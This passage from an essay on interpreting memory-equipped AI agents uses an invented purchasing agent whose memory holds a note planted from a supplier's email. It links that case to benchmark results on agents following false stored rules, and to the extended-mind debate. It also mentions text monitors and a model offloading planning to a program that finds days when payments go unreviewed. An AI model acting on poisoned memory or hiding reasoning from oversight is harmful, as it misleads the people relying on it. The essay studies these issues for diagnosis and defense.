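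$$0.400 \approx \underbrace{0.525 \times 0.714}_{\text{rule found in memory}} + \underbrace{0.475 \times 0.053}_{\text{rule not found}}.$$

Splitting the rate this way shows that a defense could remove most of the effect either by blocking the rule at the writing step or by having the agent question the rule when it reads it. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the six cases without a detected rule, the check may have missed something or the influence may have taken another route. Some may also be coincidences, because 5.3% isn't far above the 2.5% rate without any rule.

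Comparing matched cases also shows changes that an average hides. After four unrelated sessions, one agent's rate of following a false rule had fallen by only 5 percentage points, but the agent had stopped following the rule in nine of the 120 cases and started following it in three. Each case was run only once, so we can't tell how many of these changes were due to chance.

### Changing activations as the model reads

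A replay can show that a note mattered without showing how the network used it. To investigate how, an inspector can run the model on the same text with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the note, then patch the activations from that run into the original run at the note's tokens. Patching all of these tokens at every layer has the same effect on that pass as changing the text, so it adds nothing to a replay. Patching only some layers or tokens can show where the information was when it affected the choice.

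Mao and colleagues applied a related method to the memory system Mem0, whose work they divide into write, manage and read stages. Mem0 makes separate calls to a model to extract facts from a conversation (write), decide whether to add, update or delete notes (manage), and answer questions from retrieved notes (read). The researchers looked for what drives each stage using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a feed-forward layer does. They then switched off the ten most important features and measured the change in the model's preferred output.

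In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, switching off the features for managing notes changed the probability of the chosen operation by 26 points more than switching off random features did. Switching off the features for writing or reading notes had an effect detectably different from switching off random features only in the 4-billion-parameter model. The smallest model may therefore have a working mechanism for choosing what to do with a note before it can reliably process what the note says, which would fit its mistake with the car and the hiking preference. But the method doesn't trace attention, so it may miss part of how small models read and write.

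Mao and colleagues then used these features to find out which stage had caused a wrong answer. They took 193 failures by the 8-billion-parameter model, rebuilt the prompt for the final reading call, and switched off 30 features for each stage in turn. They identified the stage whose features had the largest effect on the answer as the cause. This method was correct in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the whole record of the run and 67.4% for a probe trained on labeled failures.

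The diagnosis was correct in 57.1% of cases with the 4-billion-parameter model and 70.4% with the 14-billion-parameter model. The advantage over reading the record is about six cases. Small differences are also hard to interpret because the correct labels came partly from a model that agreed with people only 79% to 84% of the time.

The diagnosis uses only the reading call, so it can distinguish mistakes only if they produce different prompts. If a fact is missing from the prompt, the model may never have extracted it, or may have extracted it and later deleted it. When both mistakes produce the same prompt, the diagnosis can't distinguish them, but the log of what the model extracted shows which one occurred.

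In another experiment, Mao and colleagues copied the values of ten late-layer features from one reading prompt to an unrelated one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this changed the most probable next token in 110 of 200 cases, but never to the first prompt's answer. The features seem to affect how the model uses its context without carrying the remembered fact. A replay with different notes couldn't have distinguished between these two roles.

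### Combining logs, replays and activations

Each kind of evidence about Wednesday's order can narrow down what is left to explain with the others. In a last invented example, the log shows that the agent wrote the supplier note on Monday after reading an email, and that the user had never mentioned a preference. Replaying Wednesday's session with and without the note shows that the note has an effect of 51 points.

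The inspector then patches the note's tokens just before the order, which lowers the probability of choosing B by only 8 points. By then, the agent has already written in its reasoning that B is the company's preferred supplier. Patching the note and that sentence together lowers the probability by 48 points. Most of the note's effect therefore passed through the written reasoning, where a text monitor could have detected it. The manager also learns from the log that the "preference" came from the supplier's own email.

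*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) combines two of these approaches more directly. It gives an agent the same memory with a real question and with a hypothetical one, and uses the difference between the resulting activations to evaluate false memories. The difference can show that the agent's internal response has shifted, but an inspector would still need a log to see where the memory came from and a replay to see whether the shift changes what the agent does.

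Random sampling limits all of this. Replays can estimate how often the sampler would pick B again, but there may be no further reason why it picked B on Wednesday. A shared random seed makes paired runs more alike, but only until their text differs. After that, the sampler applies the same random numbers to different probabilities.

The environment is a bigger problem. Snapshots help with files and databases the company controls, but not with other companies' websites or a model its provider has retired. A replay also mustn't place 200 real orders, so the company needs a stand-in for the supplier's ordering system, and the stand-in may behave differently.

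Other people's reactions are the hardest to restore. Without the note, the agent might have asked Supplier A for a quote on Wednesday. The log has no reply because the agent never sent that request. The company could ask now, but Supplier A would quote today's price.

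## Where the system to be interpreted ends

The manager is asking about the agent, which has a memory, and not only about the model. Someone who thinks activations are enough could agree that the manager also needs logs and replays, but still say that only the work on activations is interpretability, because the model is what needs interpreting and the supplier note is part of its surroundings. Long before language models existed, philosophers were arguing about whether an outside record can be part of a thinker.

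### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because he relies on the notebook as Inga relies on her memory.

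Clark and Chalmers say it takes "one step too many" to explain Otto's walk by his belief that the address is in the notebook, together with the fact that the notebook has 53rd Street in it. Otto uses the notebook for nearly everything, so every explanation of his behavior would need the same extra clause.

Clark and Chalmers then introduce Twin Otto, whose body is physically identical to Otto's but who once wrote down 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. Before either man opens his notebook, a perfect brain scan would give the same result for both, yet they are about to walk to different streets. Two purchasing agents with the same weights and different memory files are in the same position before Wednesday's session starts.

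Clark and Chalmers count only some records as part of a mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without checking it, can get at it easily, trusts it automatically, and at some point accepted each entry as true. They are less sure that this past acceptance is necessary, and they leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had planted.

By these standards, a short memory file that the model reads at the start of every session is a fairly good candidate for part of the system. A store of 10,000 notes from which a retriever picks five is a weaker one, because the retriever may not pick the note the agent needs. Agents also vary in how much they trust their memory, and those in the MemHarmBench tests didn't always follow the false rules they had stored.

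### Adams and Aizawa's objection

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, argue that thinking doesn't in fact extend outside the body. They agree that the skull has no special importance and that thinking could have extended beyond it, as digestion does in spiders that inject enzymes into their prey. But the words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on what they mean, which isn't true of Inga's memory. Otto also has to pick up the notebook, find the page and read it, which takes movement and vision that Inga's recall doesn't.

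Adams and Aizawa's later essay, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of a thinker's mind from the way the thinker interacts with it, and call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. Their earlier paper illustrates the problem with a thermostat. Its metal strip controls the heater by expanding as the room warms, but the expansion happens only in the strip.

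In a reply printed after Adams and Aizawa's essay, Clark agrees that pencils don't think, but a single neuron doesn't think either, and it can still be part of a brain that does. He cares about which kinds of connection make something part of a larger thinking system. Piredda (2017) later defended the extended mind against the same charge in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

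### "The model has to read it first"

The argument that outside material matters only through the forward pass resembles the objection that Otto has to read his notebook. On both views, the record is an input, and the thinking happens after it has been read.

Clark and Chalmers anticipated this objection and answered that calling Otto's reading "perception" already assumes that the boundary is at his skin. If Otto and the notebook form one system, reading moves information from one part of it to another, much as recall does inside a brain. We can likewise describe an agent's retrieval as input to the model or as a step inside the agent, and the mechanism is the same either way.

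If Adams and Aizawa are right, the supplier note is never part of the model's thinking, and someone who studies only that thinking could ignore the memory file, apart from the text that enters the context. But an inspector who wants to predict behavior would still need the file. Adams and Aizawa don't deny that Otto would have walked somewhere else if his notebook had contained a different address.

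In the invented replay of Wednesday's session, the agent ordered from Supplier B in 82 of 100 runs with the note and 31 of 100 without it. Imagine an inspector on Tuesday night who has the weights and the rest of Wednesday's context but hasn't seen the memory file. If the note is equally likely to be there or not, the best estimate of the chance of an order from B is

$$0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.31 = 0.565.$$

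Opening the file would change the estimate to 82% or 31%, which another year of studying the weights would not do. The reply that "the model has to read it" works for predicting the next token when the note is already in the context, but it is much less useful for predicting the next day's order.

Adams and Aizawa have a better argument for studying the model separately. They doubt that any science could cover people together with their memory aids, because address books, bulletin boards and strings around fingers have so little in common. Human memory has regularities, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, that don't apply to a card index. Similarly, thousands of companies may use one model with different files and scripts. Learning how that model treats instructions in tool results could help all of them, but a discovery about one company's memory directory might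 help nobody else.

This is a good reason to study models, though the results don't always transfer between agents. For example, the web agent's steering vector became much less effective when the format of the action list changed.

### How a cockpit remembers

The wings of an airliner are shaped for high speeds and don't provide enough lift at low ones, so the crew extends panels called slats and flaps before landing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. Getting these speeds wrong can cause a fatal accident. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, describes what the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 do:

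1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, the pilot opens a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds.
2. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with full flaps is 128 knots. The pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud.
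3. Each pilot slides four markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of an airspeed dial.
4. As the plane slows and the needle approaches a bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the next setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle.
5. On the final approach, both pilots compare their own bugs with the other pilot's and with the card.

After the third step, the pilots have to know what each speed bug stands for and watch the needle, but neither has to remember the number 152. Hutchins therefore rejects the usual description of speed bugs as memory aids. In his view, the cockpit as a whole now remembers the speeds, while the pilots' own memories are no better than before. He concludes that even a complete theory of individual memory wouldn't explain how the cockpit does this, because so much of the remembering takes place outside the pilots.

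Suppose the pilot opens the booklet to the card for 112,000 pounds by mistake, and both pilots set their bugs too low. Perfect brain scans might show that both pilots are confident the bugs are right. An investigator could find the error by comparing the weight on the card with the weight on the display a few inches away.

Hutchins bases this account on operating manuals and more than 100 flights as an observer, and calls it somewhat stylized. The account doesn't measure how well the pilots could have recalled the speeds unaided. Adams and Aizawa say that Hutchins's similar work on ship navigation is a study of computation, not cognition. They may be right that "cognition" is the wrong word, but an accident investigator would still need the card.

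Hutchins also points out that the larger system can be easier to study, because anyone can look at a card or a dial, while researchers have to infer what is in a pilot's head. An agent's memory file is likewise easier to read than its activations. But the memory entry "Supplier B is preferred" includes nothing to check it against, whereas the speed card has the weight printed next to the speeds, so the pilots can check whether it is the right card.

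### Boundaries in current AI research

Sheffield and colleagues had to decide what counts as one AI system in order to measure opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps with nothing readable in between. They count an agent that summarizes its own history or stores memories as one system, and also a whole swarm of agents that communicate. They exclude model training and any person or computer the model deals with through tool calls. The purchasing agent's notes are therefore inside the system and Tuesday's price comparison is outside it, although both reach Wednesday's session as a line of text.

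This suits the purpose of estimating how much reasoning an AI could do without writing it down. If agents passed one another vectors instead of text, a long chain of hidden reasoning could run through all of them, and measuring each agent separately would miss it. Leaving out tools is harder to defend in some cases. A model could write a program that does part of its planning, such as searching the company's calendar for days when nobody reviews payments, and the program's steps wouldn't count.

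In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) review agent design using the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's idea of cognitive artifacts. A shopping list, for example, replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognizing it on the page, without enlarging anyone's memory. Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent's memory store does the same for a model, which can recognize and use a fact in the retrieved text instead of producing it from its weights. Skills, which are stored instructions for a type of task, let the model follow a procedure instead of inventing one.

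Zhou and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers but call the line between agent and environment "a design choice", and they don't commit to the claim that the files are part of a mind. Their view still matters to an inspector because, if a memory system changes the model's task, an explanation of the model covers only the task that remains. They blame several common failures on the stored material, including outdated notes, summaries missing a necessary detail, and entries that someone has poisoned. In each case, the model might reason well from bad information.

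The widest boundary includes many agents and everything they share. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) list six ways to study such a collective. Four are established methods for single models, from testing behavior to tracing circuits inside the network, and the fifth is to ask the agents. The sixth, which the paper calls stigmergic interpretability, is to read the tool calls, shared files and other traces that agents leave in their environment. The name comes from stigmergy, the biological term for coordination through traces, as when ants follow one another's scent trails.

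One example is TerraLingua, a simulated world whose agents have limited lifespans. An agent's knowledge outlasts it only if the agent tells others or leaves something behind. An observer called the "AI Anthropologist" reconstructs the society's history from logs and from objects the agents made. The activations of the agents still running could reveal how they interpret an inherited object, but not who made it or what has since disappeared.

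Najarro and colleagues argue that such collectives are unusually easy to interpret because the agents communicate in ordinary language. That seems optimistic, since a four-word note in plain English can leave out both its source and its reason. They do warn that agents' self-reports can be deceptive, and recommend combining several kinds of evidence. Their paper is a proposal, and they don't test whether traces or activations are better for answering the same question.

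### Choosing a boundary

These researchers draw different boundaries because they want to know different things. That doesn't make every boundary equally good, because Twin Otto suggests a test. Keep everything inside the boundary fixed and change what is outside. If the answer to the question can change, the boundary is too small. In symbols, let $S$ be the state inside, $O$ and $O'$ two possible states outside, and $Q$ the answer. The boundary is large enough if

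$$Q(S,O) = Q(S,O')$$

for every difference outside that might realistically occur. Each of the boundaries above passes this test for at least one question about the purchasing agent:

- **The model and its context.** Did the model treat "Supplier B is preferred" as an instruction? With the weights and the context fixed, no change to the email, the script or the memory directory can alter the answer.
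- **The models, their stored memories and the messages between them.** How long a chain of unwritten reasoning could the system carry out? The answer would change if the agents began to save or exchange vectors, even if every model stayed the same.
- **The agent with its memory, retriever and tools.** Which supplier will the agent probably choose next Wednesday? The same model might choose differently after an edit to a note or a script.
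- **The agent with the people and other agents who share its records.** How did a supplier's sales pitch become the company's preference? The answer may involve the email, the agent's note, a second agent that copied the note, and a manager who took the copy as confirmation. Each of them might have acted reasonably on what they had.

A boundary can also include too much. Adams and Aizawa warn that if any causal connection were enough to make something part of cognition, cognition would spread into everything, a problem sometimes called "cognitive bloat". An inspector faces the same problem in practice. A storm that delayed Supplier A's trucks may also have affected the order, and if any causal connection were enough, the inspector would have to count the storm as part of the system.

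The test helps here because it counts only differences that could realistically occur and would change the answer. To predict next Wednesday's order, the inspector needs the memory file, which changes every week, but can probably leave out the operating system. But if an operating system update stops the ranking script from reading half the quotes, the prediction may fail even though the inspector has understood the model and its notes correctly. The inspector will then have to include the operating system in the system being interpreted.
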